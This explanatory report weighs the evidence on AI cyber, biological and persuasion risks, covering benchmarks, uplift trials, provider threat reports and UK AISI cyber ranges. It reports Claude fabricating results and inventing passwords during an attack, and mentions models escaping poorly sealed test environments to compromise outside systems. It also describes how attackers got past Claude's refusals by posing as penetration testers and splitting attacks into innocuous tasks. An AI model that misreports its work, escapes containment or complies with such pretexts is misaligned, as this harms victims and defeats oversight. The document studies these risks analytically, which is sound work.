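# Why the available evidence differs across AI biological, cyber and persuasion risks

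## Three AI risks and the kinds of evidence about them

General-purpose AI systems, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, write text and code, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The same abilities could help people do serious harm. A criminal who cannot program might get a model to write ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. Someone with no laboratory training might use a model to work out why their attempts to grow a dangerous microbe keep failing. A government might use one to argue with voters through thousands of fake social media accounts before an election.

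The evidence about each of these risks comes from a different source. For cyberattacks, companies and investigators have records of real operations in which the attackers used AI. Hardly anyone has comparable records for biological weapons, so researchers score models on exams and watch volunteers attempt harmless substitutes for the dangerous work. For persuasion, researchers recruit members of the public and measure whether a message from a model, or a conversation with one, changes their opinions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis to which more than 100 experts contributed, calls the evidence base for AI risks "uneven" because some risks now have solid empirical support while others still depend on laboratory studies, modelling and theory.

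### Four claims that sound alike

A headline like "AI can help build a bioweapon" could mean any of these:

1. A model can do some task that an attacker would need done (*capability*).
2. A person does better at the task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise use. Researchers call the size of that improvement *uplift*.
3. Someone has tried to use a model to do harm (*attempted misuse*).
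4. Harm followed, and it would not have happened without the model (*counterfactual harm*). A counterfactual is what would have happened without the AI.

People slide between these all the time, usually from capability to one of the others.

Most of the evidence on capability comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks on which researchers score a model, usually with no human user involved. Benchmarks cost little to run and anyone can rerun them on new models, so there are many of them. But a high score does not establish whether a beginner would know what to ask, could follow the answer, or could have found the same information with a search engine.

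Measuring uplift requires human participants. In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI and compare the results. If the task itself would be dangerous, they use a safe substitute, called a proxy task.

Persuasion doesn't fit this scheme neatly. Because the task is to change somebody's mind, even a capability test needs human participants, who are the AI's targets and not its users. In a survey experiment, the standard design, researchers randomly assign recruited participants to a message or conversation and then ask them questions. If the comparison group reads nothing, the experiment measures capability. It provides evidence about uplift only if it also includes what a campaigner would have used instead, such as a human writer. A field experiment makes the same kind of comparison in an ordinary setting and measures real behaviour, such as donations.

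The main source on attempted misuse is the threat report, in which a company describes misuse it found on its own service or in its customers' systems. The company cannot see what people do elsewhere, for example when attackers download an open-weight model (one released for anyone to run) and use it on their own machines. Threat reports can therefore show that misuse happens, but they are a poor guide to how much of it there is.

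Counterfactual harm is the hardest to establish, and the evidence for it comes from investigated incidents. An incident is a recorded event in which somebody used AI while causing or trying to cause harm, or in which an AI system itself caused harm. Investigators have to find out what the model contributed and then judge whether the attacker would have succeeded without it.

None of the first three claims implies another. People try to misuse models that turn out to be useless to them, and a model may offer uplift that no attacker has yet used. Counterfactual harm, however, requires that the model made a difference in that particular case.

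### What a trial can detect

Much of the argument over biological risk turns on a few statistical ideas, and a small invented trial is enough to introduce them.

Suppose researchers ask 100 people with no laboratory experience to each grow a harmless bacterium within a week. They randomly assign 50 people to have a chatbot and the internet, and the other 50 to have the internet alone. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a chatbot may also be keener or more skilled. With random assignment, the two groups differ on average only in whether they have the chatbot, so the internet-only group's results can be used to estimate the counterfactual, which is how the chatbot group would have done without it.

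At the end of the week 15 of the 50 people with the chatbot have succeeded (30%), against 10 of the 50 without it (20%). The risk ratio is one success rate divided by the other:

$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{15/50}{10/50} = 1.5$$

The name comes from medicine, where researchers usually count cases of illness. Here it means that people with the chatbot succeeded one and a half times as often as people without it.

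With only 100 people, a different random assignment might have put three more talented volunteers in the other group. A confidence interval expresses that uncertainty. By the usual formula, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates in this trial runs from about 0.75 to 3.0. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true ratio. This interval easily includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the result is not statistically significant. The data are compatible with any effect from cutting the success rate by a quarter to tripling it.

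This trial does not show that AI gives no uplift, because it was too small to detect a moderate effect reliably. If the true success rates were 20% and 30%, a trial with 50 people in each group would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in five. This chance of detecting a real effect of a given size is called statistical power, and raising it to the customary 80% would take nearly 300 people per group. With 500 per group and the same success rates, the confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates would shrink to roughly 1.2 to 1.9, which would be strong evidence that the chatbot helped.

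Trials need even more participants when few people succeed at the task. If 2% of people succeeded unaided and 4% succeeded with the chatbot, the AI would have doubled the success rate, but researchers would need more than 1,100 people per group for the same 80% chance of detecting the difference. This problem affects trials of difficult laboratory work.

Persuasion researchers usually report differences in percentage points instead of ratios. If average agreement with a policy is 50% in the comparison group and 58% among people who talked to the model, the effect is 8 percentage points. The reasoning about chance and sample size is the same. Participants are far easier to find, however, because answering a survey takes minutes and needs no laboratory.

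An incident has no comparison group. If a gang uses a chatbot to write ransomware and a hospital pays the ransom, there is no identical gang without the chatbot to compare it with. Investigators can look at what the gang had done before, whether it could have bought ready-made ransomware and which parts of the code the model wrote, but their conclusion about how much the chatbot helped will still be a judgement, however well informed.

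### The International AI Safety Report 2026 on each risk

Bengio and colleagues use their firmest wording for cyberattacks, where they find "strong evidence" that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers actively use AI in their operations. Most of this evidence comes from threat reports. Companies have described state-linked groups that used their models to analyse published software flaws and to write code for hacking tools. In November 2025, one developer reported an intrusion in which the attacker had automated 80–90% of the effort.

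AI systems have performed well but unevenly in tests of cyber capability. One system found 77% of the flaws that competition organisers had planted in real software. Another placed in the top 3% of a contest for high-school students but solved nothing in a professional one. Bengio and colleagues conclude that performance in controlled settings gives only limited insight into real attacks. They use no uplift trials in their assessment of cyber risk.

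They word their conclusions about harm more cautiously. Recorded attacks have increased, and one of the industry figures they quote is an 87% rise in ransomware attacks on industrial organisations in a year. But better detection could produce such a rise even if the actual number of attacks stayed the same, and causes unrelated to AI could also contribute. They judge that AI very likely contributed to the growth of phishing and deepfakes. They think it was probably secondary to other factors in data theft and the development of new attack tools, but that some of the data thieves would be unlikely to have attacked without AI. This last judgement is the only counterfactual claim in their assessment, and they base it on threat reports, without anything like a comparison group.

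They also wrote that nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a real cyberattack from start to finish. Their evidence stops at December 2025, and later incidents have made that statement largely out of date. A Reuters account in Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026) describes an open letter from around 400 scientists, published after a series of incidents in which AI models got out of poorly sealed test environments and compromised outside systems. These incidents are better evidence of capability than any benchmark because the targets were real, but they don't show attempted misuse, since they happened during testing and no criminal was directing the models.

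The evidence on biological risks is nearly the reverse, with a great deal on capability and little on anything else. Models now match or beat experts on many benchmarks of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. OpenAI's o3, for instance, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons, a much lower standard than showing that they would.

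The uplift trials have produced conflicting results. The earlier ones found no effect or a small one, generally not statistically significant. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to discount these results: the trials had few participants, who may not have resembled real attackers, and the models soon became outdated. Even with representative participants and current models, a null result from a small trial would leave the question open. A more recent study found that models stripped of their safeguards gave substantial help compared with the internet alone. The report calls this a "real-world" uplift study, which seems to overstate its realism, since the participants worked on proxy tasks. Researchers have little choice but to use proxies, because testing real bioweapons tasks could break national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, and publishing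 the results could itself be dangerous.

Even a convincing trial would leave the risk in dispute, because some experts argue that novices would still struggle to get equipment and regulated materials and to carry out complex procedures by hand. The biology chapter contains almost no evidence on attempted misuse. It cites no threat report comparable to those on cyberattacks and notes that governments classify much of the relevant data.

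Persuasion has by far the largest experiments. Bengio and colleagues tabulate seven, the biggest with 76,977 participants, and all seven found an effect. Only three included a human comparison, which is needed to judge uplift. In one, AI-written propaganda shifted agreement by 21.2 percentage points, compared with 23 for real covert propaganda written by people. In another, on policy issues, the figures were 9 points for AI and 8 for humans. The third used trivia questions, and AI did much better, with 17 points to 9 for humans. In these experiments, then, the models did about as well as human writers on political material. AI would help a campaign mainly by lowering its costs and increasing its volume of messages, which none of the three experiments measured.

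Bengio and colleagues describe the use of AI to influence people outside the laboratory as "documented but not yet widespread". AI companies that investigated influence operations on their own services found little sign that people shared the content widely, and about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated. Getting a message in front of people often costs more than writing it. People also have more to lose from changing their minds in real life than in a survey, and they hear opposing views.

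A later international assessment is less specific. The central warning of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, which the United Nations published on 1 July 2026, is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. In a summary carried by Business Standard (*Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report*), Reuters treats AI-generated misinformation as already happening but writes that AI "could be" exploited for cyberattacks and biological threats. For cyberattacks, that is hard to reconcile with the February report, in which attackers' actual use of AI is about the best-documented fact. The phrasing may come from Reuters's compression rather than the panel's judgement. Either way, a reader who saw only that sentence would assume that the evidence for cyberattacks and biological threats is similar, when it is very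 different.

The ratings below show how well the evidence on each of the three risks supports the four claims. "Strong" means several independent sources support the claim. "Partial" means some evidence exists but is indirect, thin or disputed, and "missing" means no public case or study supports the claim. The ratings also take account of evidence published since December 2025.

| Risk | Capability | Uplift | Attempted misuse | Counterfactual harm |
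|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | strong | partial | strong | partial |
| Biological weapons | strong | partial | partial | missing |
| Persuasion | strong | partial | strong | missing |

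## Recorded cases of AI-assisted cyberattack

Most people use models like Claude and ChatGPT as hosted services, which run on the developer's computers. An attacker who gets Claude to break into a company therefore leaves its developer, Anthropic, a record of what they asked for and what Claude did. The makers of ordinary hacking tools have no such record. This is a large part of why detailed accounts of AI-assisted attacks exist, and why so many come from the companies whose models the attackers used.

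### From an attack to a published case

AI providers can find cases by investigating accounts on their own services. At Anthropic, leads come from automated detection tools, enforcement staff, partner organisations and public sources, according to *Threat Intelligence*, the company's page about its investigators. The investigators read an account's activity to work out what the user was doing and, if they can, who the user is. They can often identify victims too, because an attacker usually has to name the target to the model and stolen data may pass through the same session. They ban the accounts, pass information to governments and other companies, and publish some of the cases.

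The other route starts when a security firm finds malicious software on a victim's machine and looks for signs that a model helped to make it. WithSecure did this with GREYVIBE, a Russian-speaking group that has attacked Ukrainian targets since at least August 2025. Its researchers found traces of AI generation in the group's fake images and code, pointing to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the image generator Ideogram. Design flaws in one of the group's programs, which the researchers think a model probably helped to write, also let them watch part of the operation for an extended period.

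WithSecure's researchers saw what the group did to its victims, but had to infer its use of AI from what it left behind. They have only moderate confidence that a model helped with several of the tools the group used to disguise its code. An AI provider, by contrast, can read the requests sent to its model but may not know what happened on the victim's network.

### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

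Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case from a provider. In mid-September 2025 the company noticed suspicious activity by a group it labelled GTG-1002, which it judged with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state. Investigators spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as they found them.

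The operators chose the targets and built software that split each attack into small tasks and assigned them to several copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Each task on its own looked like routine technical work. Claude was trained to refuse to help with attacks, so the operators pretended to work for a security firm testing its clients' defences. Claude then searched for weaknesses, exploited them and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. People approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in.

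The campaign targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions. Anthropic also reported that Claude made thousands of requests at the peak of the campaign, often several per second. The company's web summary originally gave the rate as thousands of requests *per second*, which was at least hundreds of times too high, and Anthropic corrected it the day after publication.

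Anthropic's widely quoted figure, that AI carried out 80–90% of the work, is an estimate based on the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. It is unclear what total the percentage refers to. In different places the company applies it to "tactical operations", to tactical work and to the whole campaign, and it puts the human share at 10–20% of "total effort". In one example from the full report, Claude works for one to four hours on finding and exploiting a weakness while a person spends two to ten minutes on review. Measured by time, the human share is only about 3–4%, if the two-minute review goes with the one-hour task and the ten-minute review with the four-hour task. Counting decisions instead, or including the weeks it may have taken to build the software, would give a much larger human share.

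Even a precise figure for AI's share of the work would not measure uplift. If AI did 85% of the work, the group might still have done the same work without it by using more staff. The group relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source security tools, which were available to it without AI.

The logs of such an attack also include the model's own reports of success, some of which are false. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, including passwords that didn't work. This is a good reason to put more weight on the handful of intrusions that Anthropic confirmed than on the 30 attempts.

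### The dispute over verification

Many security researchers didn't believe the report or thought it was exaggerated. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) collected their reactions, including that of Daniel Card, who called the report "marketing guff". A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* rated it "90% Flex 10% Value". BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information about the attacks and got no answer.

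Their main complaint was that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are the traces that identify a particular campaign, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers or the tools they used. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, explains that investigators normally publish these so that other organisations can search their own systems for signs of the same attackers. Without them, nobody outside Anthropic could do this for GTG-1002. Murray, who works on computer security at the University of Melbourne, also suggested that Claude's fabrications might explain why so few of the intrusions succeeded. That is possible, but it is hard to tell whether a handful out of 30 is low without knowing how often similar campaigns by human hackers succeed.

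The critics were right about the missing evidence, but their suspicion about Anthropic's motives is harder to assess. Anthropic sells Claude and uses the report to argue that defenders need it, but it also had to admit that attackers had fooled its safeguards with a fairly simple story.

Indicators of compromise could have helped to confirm that an intrusion took place and who was behind it. But they usually can't show whether a person or a model chose the commands, since the victim's system may record the same command either way. An outsider would need the conversation logs to check the 80–90% estimate.

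*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), published the following June, gives more detail about the case. It describes how the attackers moved through a victim's cloud systems and prepared tens of thousands of internal records for removal, and it adds that a person directed the final download. But all three authors were writing for Anthropic and used Anthropic's records, so the account of GTG-1002 still depends on the company's own reporting.

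Outsiders have since documented a similar operation. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government and private citizen records* reports that attackers used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and mid-February 2026. According to Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government Records*, the Israeli start-up Gambit Security uncovered the campaign because the attacker's logs of conversations with Claude were accessible online. The attacker accessed about 195 million taxpayer records at the tax authority alone.

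Gambit estimated that AI-assisted workflows generated around 75% of the remote commands. This figure is easier to interpret than Anthropic's for GTG-1002 because commands can be counted. The logs also contain refusals. In a transcript quoted by Claims Journal (2026), Claude objected that instructions to delete logs were a red flag, and the attacker stopped arguing and supplied a detailed plan. Claude eventually complied and ran thousands of commands on government networks, according to a news report reproduced in Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*. Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts. Because an outside firm made the discovery and the provider acted on it, this case is much better evidence than either company's unsupported word.

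The number of attackers is unsettled. Live Science describes a small group, while VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* attributes the campaign to a single person. One person breaking into nine agencies would be far stronger evidence of AI uplift than a team doing it.

### The cases Anthropic published in September 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven kinds of misuse, including influence operations and biology. Its cyber cases run from December 2025 to August 2026, and the company published indicators of compromise for several of them. The main complaint about the earlier GTG-1002 case was that it lacked such indicators, and that complaint still applies to it.

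The most extensive case is GTG-20006, a Russian espionage operation. Anthropic connects it to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The investigators found more than 20 organisations in the group's planning, reconnaissance and live operations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says the campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations, a stronger claim, since some may never have got past the planning stage. Anthropic reports that the group took email records from at least eight organisations, copied the design software for a drone's vision system and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

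Anthropic found that the group used AI at every stage. The group's AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malicious software and, if so, rebuilt the software until they couldn't. The company concludes that AI has "inverted the cost back onto defenders", because a new detection no longer slows the attacker down much, but adds "at least in theory" two sentences later. Anthropic observed the rebuilding, but the effect on defenders is a guess because the company gives no figures for how often the rebuilt software got past real defences.

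This case has outside support of a kind that GTG-1002 lacked. On 31 July 2026, before Anthropic published, Microsoft (2026) described the same group using hotel Wi-Fi networks to deliver malicious software to guests. Microsoft had been watching this activity since early May, and the security firm ReliaQuest had already reported part of it, so there is little doubt that the operation happened. Microsoft also wrote that AI supported "a significant portion" of the operation, but the evidence it gives is slight. It cites one program whose comments are consistent and thorough enough to suggest that the developer might have used an AI coding tool. Microsoft thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for their help with the investigation, so its view of the AI's role may depend partly on what they told it.

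Microsoft reported that Midnight Blizzard had been tricking people into approving false sign-ins since August 2024, and it did not consider the 2026 version fundamentally new. A state spy agency with that record would have gone after Ukrainian officials even without AI. AI probably let it work faster and against more targets, but nobody has measured by how much.

The same caution applies to the suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and threatening to leak it unless the victim pays. Anthropic describes several clusters of activity that seemed to use different tools. One operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. Another affiliate broke into a software provider and used that access to extract data belonging to about 200 of the provider's customers. The same affiliate also collected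 more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for over 40 corporate networks in about 34 hours. In a separate case, an attacker went from one stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

A provider can read times and totals like these from its records. Anthropic's statement that AI agents did "nearly all of the work" in the 34-hour theft is a broader judgement, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it measured the work. Some other details come only from the criminals, such as their statement that they could control the charging current of home electric-car chargers, which Anthropic labels as a claim.

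Its other cyber cases range from student hackers to a lone activist:

| Group | Targets | Results Anthropic recorded | Unproven or unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates | roughly 50 organisations | student data taken from an education company; access to a retailer's live systems | more than a dozen "possible" unknown software flaws found in one month |
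| GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal | about 30 AI companies in four days, after earlier attacks on hotel-booking and financial firms | AI access keys stolen from one vendor | every attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model failed |
| GTG-50029, a French-speaking political activist | 42 organisations | internal access to at least 14; about 140,000 records that included political opinions | size of the stolen databases, estimated at 12 to 26 gigabytes |

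Anthropic says it tried to assess uplift in these cases by looking at speed, scale and depth. It defines uplift as how much more harm the attackers caused with AI than they would have without it. But it has no comparison group and relies mostly on the opinion that such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. The activist's case probably supports that opinion best, since one person got into a third of the organisations on a long list and built a searchable database of political opponents. Even so, Anthropic offers no evidence of what this person could do before using Claude.

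### The 832 banned accounts

Anthropic chose its September cases because they were notable and new, and says they "aren't typical misuse". Guru and colleagues give a better idea of what is typical. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and classified each user's actions using a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques.

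Most of the 832 accounts used Claude for preparation, and 560 (67%) used it to develop malicious software. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means getting from one computer to others inside a network that the attacker has already entered. GTG-1002 did this as part of a largely automated attack and was the highest-risk actor that Anthropic had seen up to then. Such widely reported campaigns were unusual in this group. Asking a model for malicious software is only attempted misuse, because the user may never have infected anybody with it.

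Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points depend on the user's intent, skill and attempts to avoid detection, up to 35 on how much the model could contribute, and up to 30 on the actual or potential consequences. The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers are using AI for increasingly dangerous work.

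Chance is unlikely to explain the rise of nearly 23 percentage points. If about half of the accounts fell in each period, the margin of error would be only about 7 points. The selection of accounts is a bigger problem. Anthropic had to detect them first, and the authors accept that better detection may have contributed to the rise. They then kept only the accounts with enough detail to classify. A user who lets Claude Code work inside a network for hours leaves much more detail than one who asks a few questions, so the sample probably overstates how ambitious the average attacker is.

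Claude itself graded the users' technical skill, but errors in those grades would have little effect on the ranking of the accounts. When Guru and colleagues removed the skill grade from the scores, the ranking barely changed (a correlation of 0.96, where 1 would mean an identical order). Their claim that the *number* of attackers using AI is growing has weaker support. The main evidence they report is a change in percentages within a selected sample, and those percentages could rise even if the total number of attackers fell.

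Verizon, the American telecoms company, included some of these results in its annual report on data breaches, but Anthropic supplied the data, so the report doesn't independently confirm them. In Verizon's wider figures, attackers got in by exploiting software flaws in 31% of breaches, up from 20% the year before. This rise is consistent with AI making such attacks easier, but the figures don't separate attackers who used AI from those who didn't.

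### What provider records miss

The attacker in Mexico used GPT-4.1 as well as Claude, and GREYVIBE apparently used ChatGPT and Gemini, so a single provider may have records of only part of the activity. If an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own machine, no provider has any records. Investigators then have only the traces on the victim's systems, and a careful attacker can remove obvious signs of AI use, such as chatty comments in the code.

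Stolen accounts cause a different problem, because the attacker's activity appears under the victim's name. Programs connect to hosted models with an API key, a kind of password that also identifies the customer to bill. Someone who steals a company's key can run attacks at the company's expense. The activist in the September report used only stolen keys for a month and mixed the traffic with that of the keys' owners. One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used a victim's key to attack other organisations for about three weeks. Anthropic eventually found both, but nobody knows how many similar attackers it has missed.

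The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) that more sophisticated attackers may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid this monitoring. It infers that the data on the 832 accounts probably understate what the most capable attackers are doing. This seems right, although two suspected state-backed groups, GTG-1002 and GTG-20006, used Claude anyway. Presumably they thought a better model was worth the risk of getting caught. If open-weight models become good enough for the same work, attackers will no longer have that reason to use a hosted service, and providers could record fewer attacks while the real number goes up.

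## Cyber tests and how well they match real attacks

Provider records cover only attacks that used a hosted model and that the provider noticed. Tests can cover the rest, because researchers can give any model the same task, including an open-weight model that criminals could run in private. But the researchers also choose the target, which may be easier or harder to attack than a real company.

### Why a cyber test can score itself

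In the simplest kind of cyber test, capture the flag, researchers hide a string of characters in a computer system that has a weakness. A model that exploits the weakness can read the string, and a program checks whether the model's answer matches it, so nobody has to judge how good the attack was. Because the target is software, researchers can restore it from a saved copy after every run, or run the test on several copies at once. A successful attack also harms nobody if they have sealed the system off from the internet.

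Researchers can therefore test the dangerous act itself, without a proxy task. The break-in is real and only the victim is made up.

However, an automatic score covers only what the designers chose to check. A program that looks only for the secret string gives full marks to an attack so noisy that a security team would notice it within minutes.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, often before release, has made its cyber tests harder since 2023. No model could complete AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks before April 2025. A year later Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, succeeded at 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Each task tests one skill, but an intruder has to combine many. To test whether models can do this, AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated networks for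 practising or testing attacks.

### The 32-step range

AISI's best-known range is called "The Last Ones". The model starts with access to a fictional company's network and must reach a protected database and steal the data. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete them. The steps form nine milestones, and the scoring records each one the model reaches, so a run that stalls halfway still produces a result (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026).

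In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. The newer Mythos also finished 3 of 10 runs on "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had completed before.

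One success is enough to show that a model can do the whole attack. Ten runs say much less about how often it will. Suppose the true success rate is $p$. The usual exact method for a 95% confidence interval finds the lowest $p$ at which 3 or more successes in 10 would still happen 2.5% of the time, and the highest $p$ at which 3 or fewer would:

$$\sum_{k=3}^{10}\binom{10}{k}p_{\text{low}}^{k}(1-p_{\text{low}})^{10-k}=0.025 \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{10}{k}p_{\text{high}}^{k}(1-p_{\text{high}})^{10-k}=0.025$$

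One version of Mythos succeeded 3 times out of 10 and the other 6 times out of 10. The 95% confidence intervals for their true success rates run from about 7% to 65% and from about 26% to 88%, so they overlap heavily. If both versions had the same true rate of 45%, their results would still differ by at least three successes about one time in four.

Anthropic considered Mythos so dangerous that it started a programme costing over $100 million to secure important software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics thought the company was exaggerating, and that some pointed to GPT-5.5's similar scores on a range of cyber benchmarks. In AISI's tests of this attack, the newer Mythos succeeded in 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, which is too few runs to settle whether Mythos is better at it.

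The scores also depend on how much computing the testers pay for. AISI let each run use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, its paper on the first two ranges, AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that each tenfold increase in computing added roughly the same amount of progress. The researchers saw no plateau, so a well-funded attacker might get further than AISI did with the same model.

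### How fast the tasks are getting longer

AISI estimates the speed of progress from a separate set of shorter tasks. It defines a task's length as the time a human expert would need to complete it. From a model's success rates on all the tasks, AISI calculates the model's *time horizon*, the task length at which it would succeed 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes. AISI fits an exponential curve to the best models' time horizons over time to get a doubling time.

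In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. In a year, the horizon would become 2.8 times as long at the first rate and 5.9 times as long at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then well above both trends, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

These numbers are rough for several reasons. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the others. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, so the tasks can't show where its limit is. AISI keeps the cap low to make models comparable over time.

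The upward trend is harder to doubt. Leaving out any single model moves the estimated doubling time of 4.7 months only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from results by METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons on software tasks. But the time horizon measures performance on tasks like AISI's, and a doubling doesn't imply twice as many successful attacks or twice as much damage.

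### Zero Energy

In The Last Ones, the designers planted a chain of weaknesses, so a way through is guaranteed to exist. AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, has no planted route. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the network's defences. The work took five months. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

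On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had solved the simulation in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, with one further run lost to an infrastructure fault. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy every time, although it comes close to finishing The Last Ones.

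AISI gave the models only an objective, which was to gain administrative control of the fictional company's research systems. They formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The "just over five hours" reported in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) is the time of the fastest run.

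With 12 successes in 12 runs, the 95% interval for the success rate starts at about 74%, so this result is much less uncertain than 3 successes in 10 runs. But the interval applies only to repeat attacks by GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. AISI has a sample of only one network for estimating how many real companies the model could break into.

That network also had a setup error that let the models reach internal services from the start, without first breaking in through the outer machines, though they still had no passwords. AISI describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling" because a larger budget, better supporting software or human guidance could improve the results. That description is fair for the attack the models carried out, but not for the harder one AISI had intended, because nobody knows how often the models would have got in from outside.

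### What the ranges leave out

The most important omission is a security team that responds to attacks. The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive tools, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. Zero Energy has automatic protection on its machines, but no human or AI security team watched for intruders. AISI also turned off one Windows protection for technical reasons, and the systems lacked recent security updates.

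A missing defender matters because the model can fail and try again without being blocked. A model that succeeds in 30% of runs has an 83% chance of at least one success in five independent attempts. Against a real company, the first failed attempt might alert the security team, who could block the next four. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue that assessments probably need active defenders now that AI has become too capable for the simpler settings. They add that such tests would cost much more and that the results would depend on the defenders' skill.

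Other omissions make the ranges harder to break into than real networks. Zero Energy has no staff who might click on a malicious link and no forgotten old systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC thinks Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. This seems about right, but nobody has measured that share.

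Using real products as targets also makes tests more realistic. Irregular, a commercial evaluator, asks models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite". GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the labels may be a poor guide to what is difficult for an AI.

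None of these tests measures uplift, which is how much a model helps a human attacker. AISI could measure it by running a trial on Zero Energy with security professionals or complete beginners as the attackers. Bengio and colleagues used no uplift trials for cyber risk. The RAND report compares AI agents with people, which can show whether an agent could replace a skilled attacker but not how much it would help one. A model that solves a range in every run could presumably help a beginner a great deal, but it might only save an expert time.

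### When tests reached real organisations

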